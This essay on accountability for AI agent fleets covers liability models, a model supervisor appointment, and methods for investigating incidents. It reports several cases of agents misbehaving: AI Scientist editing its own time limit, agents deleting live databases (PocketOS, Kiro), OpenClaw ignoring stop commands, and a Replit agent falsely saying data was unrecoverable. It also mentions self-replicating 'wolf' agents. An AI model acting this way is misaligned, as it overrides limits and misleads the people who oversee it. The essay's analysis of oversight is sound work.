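| The builder | Do the same by default for all of its 1,000 customers, at a total cost of £200,000 | £200 per customer |

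More reviewing would cost nearly four times as much as the losses and would still miss some errors. The builder can solve the problem most cheaply if many of its customers need the same protection. If only the wholesale company needs it, the IT department can solve it for less. The employee is almost never the cheapest cost avoider, except for an error already open on her screen.

A court could spend years and a lot of money on experts to establish figures like these. Strict liability avoids most of that work because the deployer has to pay for any harm its agents cause, even if it was careful, and so works out the figures itself. The wholesale company chooses the size of its fleet and keeps the savings. If it doubles the fleet, more than twice as many errors get through, and the company would pay for those too. It can negotiate with the builder over how to divide the cost.

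Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The EU's new Product Liability Directive closes some of these gaps. For products sold after 9 December 2026, the maker of defective software can be liable even if it wasn't careless. But the directive compensates only individuals and doesn't cover data that people use for work, so a firm whose customer account disappeared would get nothing under it.

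In *We don't need to panic about AI*, the economist Quiggin (2026) points out that people already blame companies for their computers' failures. In the 1960s, "the computer made a mistake" was a common excuse. But when network failures at Telstra and Optus left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number, people blamed the two companies, not the computers. Quiggin thinks people should treat a security breach by an AI agent the same way.

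#### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, want to borrow from how medieval English law dealt with dangerous animals. They sort AI systems into four classes by how much harm the systems can do and whether an identifiable person or organisation is responsible for them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives examples of each class.

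| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong advice about the rules | "Pit bull": a system that helps decide which emergency patients come first |
| No clear owner | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents after their makers have lost control |

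In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock compares AI agents to animals. The owners of Pomeranians and pit bulls answer for the harm they do, and regulators watch the pit bulls more closely. People would mostly tolerate foxes, although someone who deliberately released a malicious model could still be liable. A wolf's victim has nobody to sue. Weinstock suggests giving agents the digital equivalent of a dog collar, so that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't identify its owner. He also worries about agents that somebody set to work long ago and forgot, which he compares to stray dogs.

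The wholesale company's fleet clearly has an owner. Weinstock regards access to money as a sign of danger, so agents that correct invoices may count as dangerous. The company would answer for them whether or not they do.

The proposal is less clear about the employee. She didn't choose or train the agents, so she is more like a kennel worker holding twenty leads than a dog owner. If a court treated her as the owner because her name was on the company's form, the proposal would create a moral crumple zone. Each agent should therefore carry the company's name.

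#### Liability that follows the authority given

An older idea is to base liability on how much authority someone delegated. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, recall that Roman law held masters liable for business done by the people they enslaved, who had no legal personality. A master was fully liable for a deal he had directly ordered. If the enslaved person was managing a fund the master had set aside, the master was liable only up to its value.

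A modern version could make the wholesale company pay in full for what it told its agents to do, and up to a fixed sum for what they decided themselves. This would make the risk easier to insure. But a customer whose loss exceeded that sum would bear the rest, and the company could reduce its liability by giving vague instructions. It would be safer to limit what the agents can spend or delete than to cap compensation.

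Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an AI system's goals, its capacity to predict consequences and its safety design, and then map how the choices of developers, deployers and users contributed to the harm. They don't propose reviving the Roman rule. They warn that without this analysis, liability may fall on the nearest person regardless of how much control that person had, and give the Uber crash as an example. Their map would at least show the decision about delete permissions next to the employee's approval.

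*Acting with AI* (2026) starts from how a person and an agent worked together. If the person used the agent purely as a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies. If the two planned the work together, the case resembles hiring an independent contractor, where much depends on how far the hirer controlled the work. The wholesale employee planned very little with her agents. She received them with the job already defined, so applying this test would shift attention from her to the people who defined it.

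Strict liability could discourage a small company from using agents that would have prevented more harm than they caused, or drive out a builder that can't afford insurance. This is a serious worry for new products, but less so for a wholesaler with twenty agents, whose insurer can set premiums based on its record. Strict liability also doesn't stop the company from dismissing the employee. It only removes the legal advantage of proving that she was careless and the company wasn't.

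### Whether protected supervisors would grow careless

Someone who can't be punished may stop paying attention. The best evidence for this comes from the study by Kropp and colleagues, in which managers found fewer errors in work labeled as coming from an AI "employee" and also held individuals less accountable for mistakes. That doesn't prove that lower accountability made the managers less careful, since the label may have made them trust the work more.

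There is also evidence that feeling responsible does little to keep people alert. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people said they accepted responsibility when operating an autonomous vehicle, but their sense of agency, roughly the feeling that they were the ones acting, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong. The more they trusted the vehicle, the less likely they were to stay aware of the situation. The study measured intentions, which may differ from what people do on the road.

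The bank employees who swore to foreclosure affidavits are a more practical example of why a threat works only on someone who can respond to it. They made false statements under oath, which can be a crime, and kept signing because their managers gave them no time to read the affidavits.

Protection from penalties can also encourage people to report errors. In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. A supervisor with similar protection would have less reason to hide a near miss.

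None of this supports complete immunity. The UK's user-in-charge loses protection if they ignore a fair request to take over, and a fleet supervisor should lose it if she ignores an alert she had time to answer.

### Whether anyone would still have to answer

If a builder, a deployer, a manager and a supervisor share responsibility, each can blame the others. SmarterArticles describes a framework from the journal Digital Society that calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's work.

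MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* accepts part of this. It uses the Uber crash to argue that nobody could name a single culprit and that the old search for one is losing relevance. But Arizona prosecutors did name a single culprit. When a company declines to say who decided what, people still look for someone to blame and settle on the person who is easiest to find.

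Talk of "autonomous" agents makes this more likely. AIhub's essay on the accountability vacuum distinguishes two meanings of the word. For Kant, a being is autonomous if it can give itself moral laws, which is why it can be responsible. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it runs without someone directing it in real time. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, another member of the MIT panel, warned that saying agents "decide" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility.

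Under joint and several liability, a victim of several wrongdoers can collect the whole sum from any one of them, who then has to recover the others' shares. Florida doesn't generally use this rule for negligence, so Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation in the Benavides case. Under the rule, a firm whose records the agents deleted could sue the wholesale company for the full amount, and the company would then have to seek the builder's share.

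This works for compensation, but a victim may also want to know what happened. One person can owe that explanation without taking the blame or paying. The wholesale employee could tell the customer what happened that morning and that someone else had set the permissions, but only if her employer lets her say so.

### Companies that cut control to cut liability

A rule that links liability to control gives a company a reason to reduce its own control or that of its employees. Suppose the wholesale company takes away the employee's power to pause the agents. She can no longer be at fault for failing to pause them, so the company has less fault of hers to answer for. A customer would then have to prove that the company itself was careless in running the fleet that way, which would require obtaining its internal records.

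Some legal tests already have this weakness. In American copyright law, someone is vicariously liable for another's infringement only if they had the right and ability to supervise it. Mukherjee and Chang note that this test may not cover the user of an AI that works too independently to be supervised. The contractor test in *Acting with AI* could have a similar effect, because a company that hires a contractor can often avoid liability by not directing the work.

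The remedy is to treat removing control as a decision. Under Flemisch's principle, the manager who removed the pause button stays responsible, because that manager had authority over the fleet at the time. Under strict liability, the company pays for the lost records whether or not anyone could have paused the agents, so it can't avoid liability by removing the button. It would then decide whether to keep the button based on whether it prevented losses.

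But strict liability works only when somebody claims for the harm. If agents cause thousands of losses as small as the Cigna patients' bills, letting them happen can be cheaper for the company than paying a supervisor who could stop them. A regulator would then have to demand proof of working oversight before the fleet starts.

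## Writing an appointment that matches responsibility to control

A company can settle much of this in advance, in the document that appoints the supervisor. The wholesale company might write only "X is accountable for all agents in the billing team", where X is the employee with twenty agents. "All" lets the company add agents without asking her, and "accountable" could mean that she has to explain, take the blame or pay. The line gives her no powers, time or information.

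Passi and Singh advise deployers that oversight needs dedicated time, training and staff as well as a named responsible person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more practical detail and includes examples from companies. The companies describe their own systems, so the examples are better evidence of what an employer can arrange than of how well the arrangements work.

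### Which agents and how many

The appointment should start with a list of the agents and what each may do. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity, issued by one central system and tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. That makes the list easy to maintain, but it could let an administrator attach a new agent to X's name in a few clicks. An agent should therefore count as hers only after she has accepted it in writing. Agents can start other agents, and these should also count towards her total.

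The list should specify which actions each agent may take freely, which need approval and which it can't take. IMDA prefers to enforce these limits with access controls rather than written instructions. Passi and Singh illustrate why with a test of AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When some experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it. If the log shows an agent doing something the list rules out, the limit probably existed only in its instructions.

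The list also needs working hours. Stability Solutions, one of the companies in the framework, runs 26 agents around the clock. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action by default when they can't reach the human supervisor. This would slow the billing team's work at night, but it would keep X from answering for what the team does during those hours.

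The company can get around a maximum number of agents by giving each agent more work, so the appointment should also limit the number of consequential actions per day, based on the coverage calculation. X can review 100 a day, about what the twenty agents produce once they can't merge or delete records, but that would take all five of her hours. It would be safer to give X 80 and a deputy 20, which leaves X an hour for alerts and logs and keeps the deputy in practice for X's days off.

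Once the agents reach the limit, further actions should wait until the next day, and nobody should be able to start another agent. When this fails, it is usually because the company raises the limit whenever the agents reach it. An investigator can check whether X's review time went up as well.

### The power to stop and refuse

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system, have published a rule that makes a person answer for an AI's work. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, says that an AI agent must not sign off a contribution. The person who submits the contribution must review all the AI-generated code, sign off the contribution and take "full responsibility" for it.

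This sounds a lot like X's one-line appointment, but the contributor has far more control. The assistant "must never send anything itself" when it finds and fixes a bug, so the person decides whether to send the report. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors not to submit anything they can't understand and defend, and maintainers may reject the work outright. A contributor with twenty agents can also choose to submit only one small change a month, while X can't choose to correct only one invoice a month.

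Sasha Levin, who wrote the kernel rule after a 2025 meeting of maintainers, did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The rule isn't proof that sign-offs work, but a company should still copy how it requires a sign-off while letting the person refuse to give it.

For X, this means the power to pause any agent, refuse any action and remove any permission without asking first. Passi and Singh would also have the company specify who can revoke an agent's credentials, order it to redo its work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Adding a permission should need an executive's approval, because an agent with a permission it shouldn't have can destroy records, while wrongly removing one delays some invoices.

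These powers are worth little if X is penalized for using them. If her manager judges her by the number of invoices processed, every pause counts against her, so the appointment should rule out judging her that way.

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping. At the error and catch rates in the earlier example, X's 80 daily reviews should lead to about 11 refusals in a month of 20 working days, so a month without any would need an explanation. A good fleet may rarely need the stop button, so the company should have X use it in a drill every few months. It is a bad sign if nobody has pressed it even in a drill.

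IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from everyone else's. This could easily backfire. If nine supervisors approve everything without reading it, the analysis would flag a tenth who reads the requests and rejects some of them.

### Review time, logs and training

Passi and Singh want companies to recognise oversight as part of the job instead of adding it informally to a full workload. X's five hours therefore need to be in her schedule, and someone else needs to take over the work she used to do in that time. Other tasks will creep back in, and this will be visible in the time stamps on her reviews. If her typical review falls from three minutes to one, or she starts approving things at nine in the evening, she no longer has the time she was promised.

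The agents can save some of her time by supplying evidence with each request. The Linux kernel documentation requires an AI assistant to try to reproduce any non-trivial bug it finds, test its fix and state what it couldn't test, because maintainers were wasting too much time on unverified reports. A billing agent could similarly attach the original invoice, the order and the proposed correction. It should not just explain its reasoning, since IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately describe what it did.

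X needs to be able to read the logs without asking permission. The logs should also record who gave the agents each permission and when. Otherwise, they will show her approvals but not her managers' decisions. IMDA recommends making records of failures impossible to delete. Some of the records may belong to the builder, so Passi and Singh advise deployers to adopt the agents only if they get access to those records and the right to an independent assessment. They also want the company to define in advance what counts as an incident. The definition should include an agent using a tool without authorisation, even if no data leaked.

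X is likely to lose access to the logs when she needs it most, because companies often lock suspended employees out of their systems. The appointment should let X or her representative see the relevant records during any investigation, including after she has left. The warning sign before an incident is that she has to ask the IT department for a log and wait for it.

Practising on the errors these particular agents make would be more useful than the slides and signature that training can be reduced to. X0PA, a recruitment software company in the Singapore framework, trains users to recognise cases its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths. For X, those might be suppliers that share a parent company or invoices in two currencies. IMDA also warns that people may forget how to do the work themselves, which would leave the billing team unable to do it during an outage. If X can no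 longer correct an invoice by hand, she probably can't judge an agent's correction either.

The appointment should say what X practised and how she did in the planted-error test. "X has received adequate training" mostly protects her employer.

### A second person for irreversible actions

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. One tired reviewer isn't enough for the most serious of these. If X misses 30 per cent of errors and a second reviewer independently misses 30 per cent, only 9 per cent get past both. But if the second reviewer trusts X and signs without checking, 30 per cent still get through.

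The second person should therefore decide without seeing X's answer, preferably using different information. When a supplier's bank details change, X can check the documents while her colleague rings the supplier on a number the company already had. If the two never disagree, or the second approval always follows within seconds of the first, only one person is reviewing the decision.

Double review takes twice the time, so the company should reserve it for a few actions a day and limit the damage from the rest automatically. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, sets such a limit on the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the system blocks anything above it. This kind of limit works at any speed and isn't affected by fatigue, but an agent can still pay the wrong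 person a sum within the limit.

### Who else answers

X's appointment should also name the people who control what she doesn't. PwC Singapore divides responsibility among four groups for an agent system that drafts internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the company should use the system for this purpose and whether the oversight is suitable. A risk team advises on controls, and the developers build and monitor the system and manage model updates. The people who use the drafts review them before relying on them.

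The billing team could copy this fairly directly. The head of finance would answer for the number of agents, their permissions and X's time. The IT department would answer for setting up the permissions and logs, and X would answer for her reviews. But PwC's reviewers have an easier job than X, because a bad draft causes no harm until someone uses it.

The appointment is an internal document, so it can't bind the builder. If the company wants the builder to answer for agents that break a clear rule, or to announce model updates in advance, it has to get those promises in the purchase contract. X should see the relevant clauses. If the builder has promised nothing, the appointment should state that the company answers for that part, or it will seem that X does.

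The head of finance should sign the appointment too. Passi and Singh recommend oversight at several levels, with a way for teams to escalate problems. X needs to know whom to call and how fast that person must respond. A good default is to keep a paused agent paused until that person responds. If only X writes anything after a near miss, the other people who signed the document probably aren't sharing the responsibility.

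### Indemnity and insurance

An indemnity is the employer's promise to cover what a claim costs X. Insurance is a separate promise by an insurer, which matters if the employer goes bankrupt. IANS Research (2023) advises chief information security officers that the indemnity should be in the employment agreement and is subject to state and federal law.

X's indemnity should pay for her own lawyer, since the company's lawyer represents the company, and it should continue after she leaves. The company should also promise not to recover from her what it pays customers. An exception for dishonesty is reasonable, but one for negligence would remove most of the protection, because a customer would accuse her of negligence.

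Security officers have worried about personal liability for longer than agent supervisors have, and their experience with insurance isn't encouraging. Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company's leaders, but having the job title "director" isn't enough to qualify an employee. According to JD Supra, a security officer is covered only if the policy lists them by name or they become an officer under the company's charter and bylaws. In Gartner's *Are U.S. Organizations Insuring Against CISO Liability Risk?*, only 40 per cent of respondents said their employer's policy included them. An ordinary employee in a billing team is much less likely to be included. Cyber insurance does cover individual employees, according to JD Supra, so it may be the better option.

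Insurers are also starting to exclude AI. Until recently, ordinary policies often covered AI losses simply because they didn't mention them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers worry about one fault causing thousands of identical claims, as when a badly adjusted AI camera approves an entire defective production run. A fleet of identical agents poses the same risk. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. It applies to general liability insurance, so it would matter more to a supervisor of forklifts than to X.

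Another exclusion, from the insurer Berkley, is more relevant to X. Berkley wrote this "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance and errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. It reportedly extends to the customer's internal policies and procedures on AI (Carrier Management, 2026), and an insurer could perhaps argue that X's appointment is one of those. Nobody knows yet how many insurers will adopt such exclusions or how courts will read them, and some insurers may charge extra to cover AI instead.

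The law firm Fenwick warns that insurance cover is splitting across several kinds of policy, so there may be no single policy that covers everything. The appointment should name the policy that protects X, and at every renewal the company should confirm in writing that the policy still covers her supervision of the agents. If nobody in the company can identify the policy, she should assume she isn't covered.

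Neither indemnity nor insurance replaces X's salary if the company dismisses her, which is the more likely outcome. A promise to investigate before disciplining her, and not to punish her for errors that never reached her, is probably worth more to her than any insurance policy.

### When the appointment ends or reopens

X agreed to supervise particular agents with particular permissions, and her agreement shouldn't carry over automatically when either changes. IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes start a review. Its examples include model updates, changed tools, a new business context and worse performance. Small changes, such as a reworded instruction, can go through a lighter check.

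A new model, a new tool, wider permissions or more agents should suspend X's appointment until she has taken another planted-error test and signed again. The same should happen if her deputy leaves or her other duties grow. During a suspension, the company can keep the old version running, or the head of finance can answer for the new one. The company shouldn't treat her silence as consent. The appointment should also expire after six months, and X should be able to give it up without losing her job.

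Builders may update models without asking the customer, so this term can be broken without anyone in the company deciding anything. This is easy to check in the log. If the model version is newer than X's last signature, she is answering for an agent she hasn't accepted.

### The billing team's appointment, rewritten

A full version for the twenty agents fits on about a page:

1. X supervises the twenty agents on the attached list. Nobody may add an agent, or give these agents more work than clause 3 allows, without her written consent.
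2. The agents may answer suppliers and propose corrections to invoices. They have no access that would let them merge or delete customer records.
3. Every consequential action waits for approval. X reviews up to 80 a day and her deputy up to 20. Beyond that, or when neither is at work, the agents wait.
4. X has five hours a day for this work, and a colleague has taken over her former duties for those hours.
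5. X may pause any agent, refuse any action and remove any permission. Nobody will count this against her. Only the head of finance may add a permission.
6. A change to a supplier's bank details also needs the deputy's approval, after a call to the supplier.
7. X may read all logs, including the history of permissions. She or her representative keeps access to the relevant records during any investigation.
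8. X answers for careful reviews, for acting on alerts during her hours and for reporting when she can't keep up. The head of finance answers for the agents' number, permissions and tasks, and for X's time. The IT department answers for the access controls and logs. The builder's duties are in the attached contract.
9. The company will not discipline X for an error that never reached her, or only because a careful review missed one. It will pay her legal costs and any damages unless she acted dishonestly.
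10. This appointment ends after six months. It is suspended if the model, tools, permissions or number of agents change, until X has passed a new test and signed again.

Clause 9 is needed because, at the same error and catch rates as before, X would miss about one error every four working days even when doing her job properly. If each miss were a disciplinary matter, nobody could keep the job for long.

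The table shows how the new version would treat some possible failures. Under the one-line version, the company could have blamed X for all of them.

| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| X has time to review a correction but approves it after four seconds, and it is wrong | X |
| X spends three minutes on a correction and misses a well-hidden error | X explains what she checked, but isn't at fault |
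| An agent deletes a customer's record | The IT department, if it left the access open; the head of finance, if they restored it |
| The head of finance adds ten agents, and one overpays a supplier | The head of finance |
| The queue grows for a month, and X tells nobody | X for her silence; the head of finance for not looking |
| The builder changes the model overnight, and the agents misread invoices | The builder, as far as its contract goes; otherwise the company |

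The new version also makes some accusations against X easier to prove. If she has a written right to pause every agent and never uses it, she can hardly claim she was powerless. That is fair if she can actually pause them, which she should check by testing the stop button and the permission settings before she signs.

The company has reasons to resist, since the document takes up a deputy's time and a customer's lawyer might one day read clause 8 aloud in court. But the document would also help the company show that it had taken its oversight seriously.

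### If the employee can't negotiate

Few employees in X's position could get an employer to agree to ten clauses. Even security executives often can't or don't change their contracts. In Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?*, 60 per cent of 100 respondents were protecting themselves by documenting roles and responsibilities for incident response, but only 25 per cent were updating their employment contract. Nine per cent were looking for a job with better protection.

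X could start by asking for a small change in wording, to "X is the first contact for the billing agents." The company loses nothing by this, and everyone still knows whom to call. X is then answerable for an explanation, without any suggestion that she controls everything the agents do.

If the company refuses, X can put the limits in writing herself. A short email to her manager is enough: "The agents take about 600 consequential actions a day and I have time to review 100. I will check changes to bank details first. I can't check the other 500. Please tell me if you want me to do this differently." The email should include numbers and a date, and she should send it again whenever the fleet grows. SecurityInfoWatch's *Safeguarding the CISO* similarly advises security officers to record even minor actions as evidence of good faith. She should find a lawful way to keep a copy, because the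 company could dismiss her for taking customer data home.

Such an email proves that the company knew about the problem. That could help X a good deal in a British employment tribunal or a negligence case, but less against a dismissal in most of the United States. The email doesn't prevent errors, and it also proves that X knew. If she writes that she can't check 500 actions and then approves them all anyway, it becomes evidence against her.

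She therefore has to act consistently with what she wrote. If the system allows it, she can leave unchecked actions unapproved. If her manager tells her to approve them anyway, she can add a note such as "approved on instruction, not reviewed". A lawyer, or anyone else whose signature certifies a check, can't do this and should refuse to sign. For X, the note at least stops the log from showing a review that never took place. Her manager may well dislike the note, so it helps if several supervisors agree to write the same thing.

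## Investigating an agent failure without stopping at the nearest person

The wholesale company's incident form has a line for the person responsible, and a manager can fill it in before anyone has opened a log. An investigator should leave that line until last, after establishing the causes. First, they should save the records, put the agents' actions and the people's decisions into one timeline, and find out who set the goal, the permissions, the number of agents and the deadlines. Then they can ask what the supervisor could have seen and stopped, and whether a competent colleague would have done better in her place.

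The Kemeny Commission and the NTSB worked in roughly this order, but they were independent of the companies they examined. A company that investigates its own agents should at least give the job to someone who had no part in setting them up.

### Saving the records

Somebody will want to fix the problem at once, but the fix can destroy evidence. If the IT department removes the agents' delete permission before anyone copies the settings, it may be hard to prove later that the agents ever had it. The investigator should first save the settings, the logs of all twenty agents, the model version, the agents' instructions and the list of requests that were waiting for the employee at the time.

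Emails and drafts matter too. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for that meeting. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the outages, and the later one didn't. The writer may have removed the claim after learning it was wrong, but an investigator who has only the final version wouldn't know to ask why it was removed.

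An agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence than its log. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, who runs the company, asked the agent why. He reproduces its answer, a long list of the safety rules it had broken, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. But a language model writes such an answer afterwards, and the answer can be contrite and plausible whether or not it is right. The list is useful as a set of claims to check against the log. Tech Policy Press reports that an agent made by Replit told its user he couldn't recover his deleted data when in fact he could.

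### Putting people into the timeline

Agents leave far more traces than the people around them do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined a public collection of 63 items and found it much easier to see what agents had done than whether a person had intervened, made an independent judgement, repaired something or objected.

An entry that reads "approved" may not have come from a person. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a coding service in which an agent rates the risk of each change against criteria that a person set once. In the record, the resulting approval looks the same as one from a person who read the change. The investigator has to ask who or what approved each step, and use emails and interviews to learn about the earlier decisions.

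For the wholesale company, the timeline might look like this (the dates and times are invented):

| When | What people decided or did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The manager allows the agents to delete records, against the IT department's advice | |
| 1 June | The manager raises the fleet from eight agents to twenty and sets a deadline for cleaning up the database | |
| 14 September, 10:02 | The employee opens a proposed refund | |
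| 10:03 | She is still checking the refund | One agent merges two firms' accounts and deletes the "duplicates" |
| 15:10 | A customer calls, and she learns of the merge | |

An investigator who started with the agents' logs on 14 September would find only one person, the employee. They would have to go back to March to find the manager.

### What she could have seen and stopped

For each moment in the timeline, the investigator should reconstruct what was on the employee's screen. The four conditions of oversight (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) are a good checklist for this. The most important times are when she could first have noticed the problem and when the harm became irreversible. If the deletion was permanent at 10:03 and nothing reached her until the call at 15:10, paying closer attention wouldn't have helped. The case against her is much stronger if an alert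 appeared at 9:50.

The investigator should also test whether the stop button works. Tech Policy Press describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She had told it only to suggest what to delete and to wait for her approval, but the agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she shut the program down by hand. A log of the incident would show that she had set a clear limit and tried repeatedly to stop the agent, but had no control over it until the end.

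### The substitution test

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described a test of blame that he took from Neil Johnston, a researcher in aviation safety. The investigator considers whether someone else who does the same work, with similar training and experience, would probably have acted differently given how events looked at the time. If not, blaming the person achieves little, because the next one would make the same mistake. Reason also suggested asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same.

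The test is one question in a series. Before asking it, an investigator has to rule out that the person intended the harm, was drunk, or knowingly broke a rule that people could reasonably follow.

With AI agents, a company can run the test as an experiment. It can load that morning's requests into a test copy of the system and give them to five colleagues at the original speed, without telling them what went wrong. If all five miss the bad merge, the company can hardly claim that a competent person would have stopped it. If competent reviewers normally caught 70 per cent of such errors, all five would miss one only about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If four of the five catch it, the company has reason to ask why the employee didn't.

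Asking whether a colleague would have caught the error in her place means giving the colleague her workload too. Someone who receives only the bad merge and has ten minutes to study it will probably find the error, but that is little evidence that someone with twenty agents running would find it.

The main weakness of the test is that everybody in a workplace may have the same bad habit. Most of the Wells Fargo employees who signed affidavits without reading them would have passed, because their colleagues did the same. Courts don't always accept common practice as a defence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, which would have warned of a storm, even though most owners didn't supply radios. When an employee passes because everyone clicks through approvals in four seconds, the investigator should apply the test to the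 manager who let that become normal, and ask whether a competent manager would have doubled the fleet without checking how long a review takes.

### Causes before fault

A cause is anything without which the harm wouldn't have happened or would have been less serious. In the wholesale case, the causes include the delete permission, the missing backup, the way the agents identified duplicates and perhaps the deadline. Some causes are nobody's fault, such as the two firms' similar names.

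Listing the causes first makes it harder to end the investigation at the employee. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East points out that removing one individual rarely deals with the deeper causes of an organisation's failure. If the company dismisses her and keeps the delete permission, her successor will inherit the same problem.

The investigator can then ask, for each human decision on the list, whether the person had the information, time and authority to decide better, and whether a competent peer would have done so. If the employee had all three and most of her peers would have stopped the agent, she was negligent in the ordinary sense. If she lacked any of the three and the company blames her anyway, she is in a moral crumple zone. Both can be partly true, as with Rafaela Vasquez in the Uber car, who neglected her task and also took the blame for other people's decisions.

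### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage while engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times reported the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon disputed the report the same day. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the outage had happened.

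The table compares the newspaper's report with the replies from Amazon and its spokespeople. The account of the report comes from The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and GeekWire.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | A system that customers use | Only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one region |
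| For how long? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What did Kiro do? | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No mention of a deletion |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let the agent make changes, and nobody else had to approve them | "User error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access |
| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | Not in AWS |

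The two accounts agree on more than the argument suggests. In both, an AI tool was involved, though Amazon called this "a coincidence", and an engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon also says it later introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This fits the report that no second person had to approve the December change.

The accounts differ on what to call the cause, how serious the outage was and whether it was the second of its kind. Amazon's blog post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The denial is therefore about which part of the company had the problem, and doesn't settle whether an AI tool contributed to it.

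Amazon's reply neither mentions nor directly denies the deletion or the 13 hours. The reported version leaves out what the engineers had asked Kiro to do. Neither account establishes who set up the faulty role, so the "user" in "user error" could be the engineer who ran Kiro or an administrator who had given that engineer too much access months earlier. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests that the engineer may not have chosen them.

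It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, so somebody approved the deletion, somebody had changed the default, or the safeguard failed. An engineer who clicked "approve" on a request that plainly described deleting a live environment would be seriously at fault. If the whole team had turned the requests off to save time, and the managers knew, the fault would lie mostly with the managers.

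The investigator would also ask who wanted the engineers to use Kiro. Gizmodo describes Amazon as pushing the tool hard, reportedly by telling staff to prefer it to other companies' products. Tech Policy Press mentions a target of using it for 80 per cent of engineers' weekly work. Amazon neither confirms nor denies this target in its public replies. If the target existed, it belongs in the timeline next to the engineer's decision to use the agent.

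A competent colleague would have had the same tool and, according to the Financial Times, the same freedom to act without a second approval, so the substitution test gives less reason to blame the individual engineer. But a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without intervening. If so, a careful engineer might have watched more closely, and a careful manager would have required a second approval before December.

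Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. This is close to a substitution test for the agent, with a person in Kiro's place. Gizmodo answers that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. Neither point helps much in explaining the failure unless we know how often an engineer with the same permissions would delete a live environment to solve the same problem. If an engineer would almost never do it, Kiro's choice was a cause alongside the permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that is weaker support than a published comparison.

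According to The Decoder, the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with the claim that this was simply user error. They suggest that Amazon saw missing peer review as part of the problem, but they don't prove that working without it earlier was negligent. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

The public evidence supports two causes, the broad permissions and the lack of a second approval, and probably a third, Kiro's choice to delete. It doesn't show that the engineer was negligent. Amazon didn't name the engineer, so this isn't the kind of moral crumple zone Vasquez was in. Still, calling the outage "user error" protects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells to other companies. Engineers at those companies could hear the same phrase after their own outages.

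### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

A few weeks later, Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed again, this time about the shopping website. One outage in March 2026 had kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the newspaper's report that senior vice president Dave Treadwell wanted more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement.

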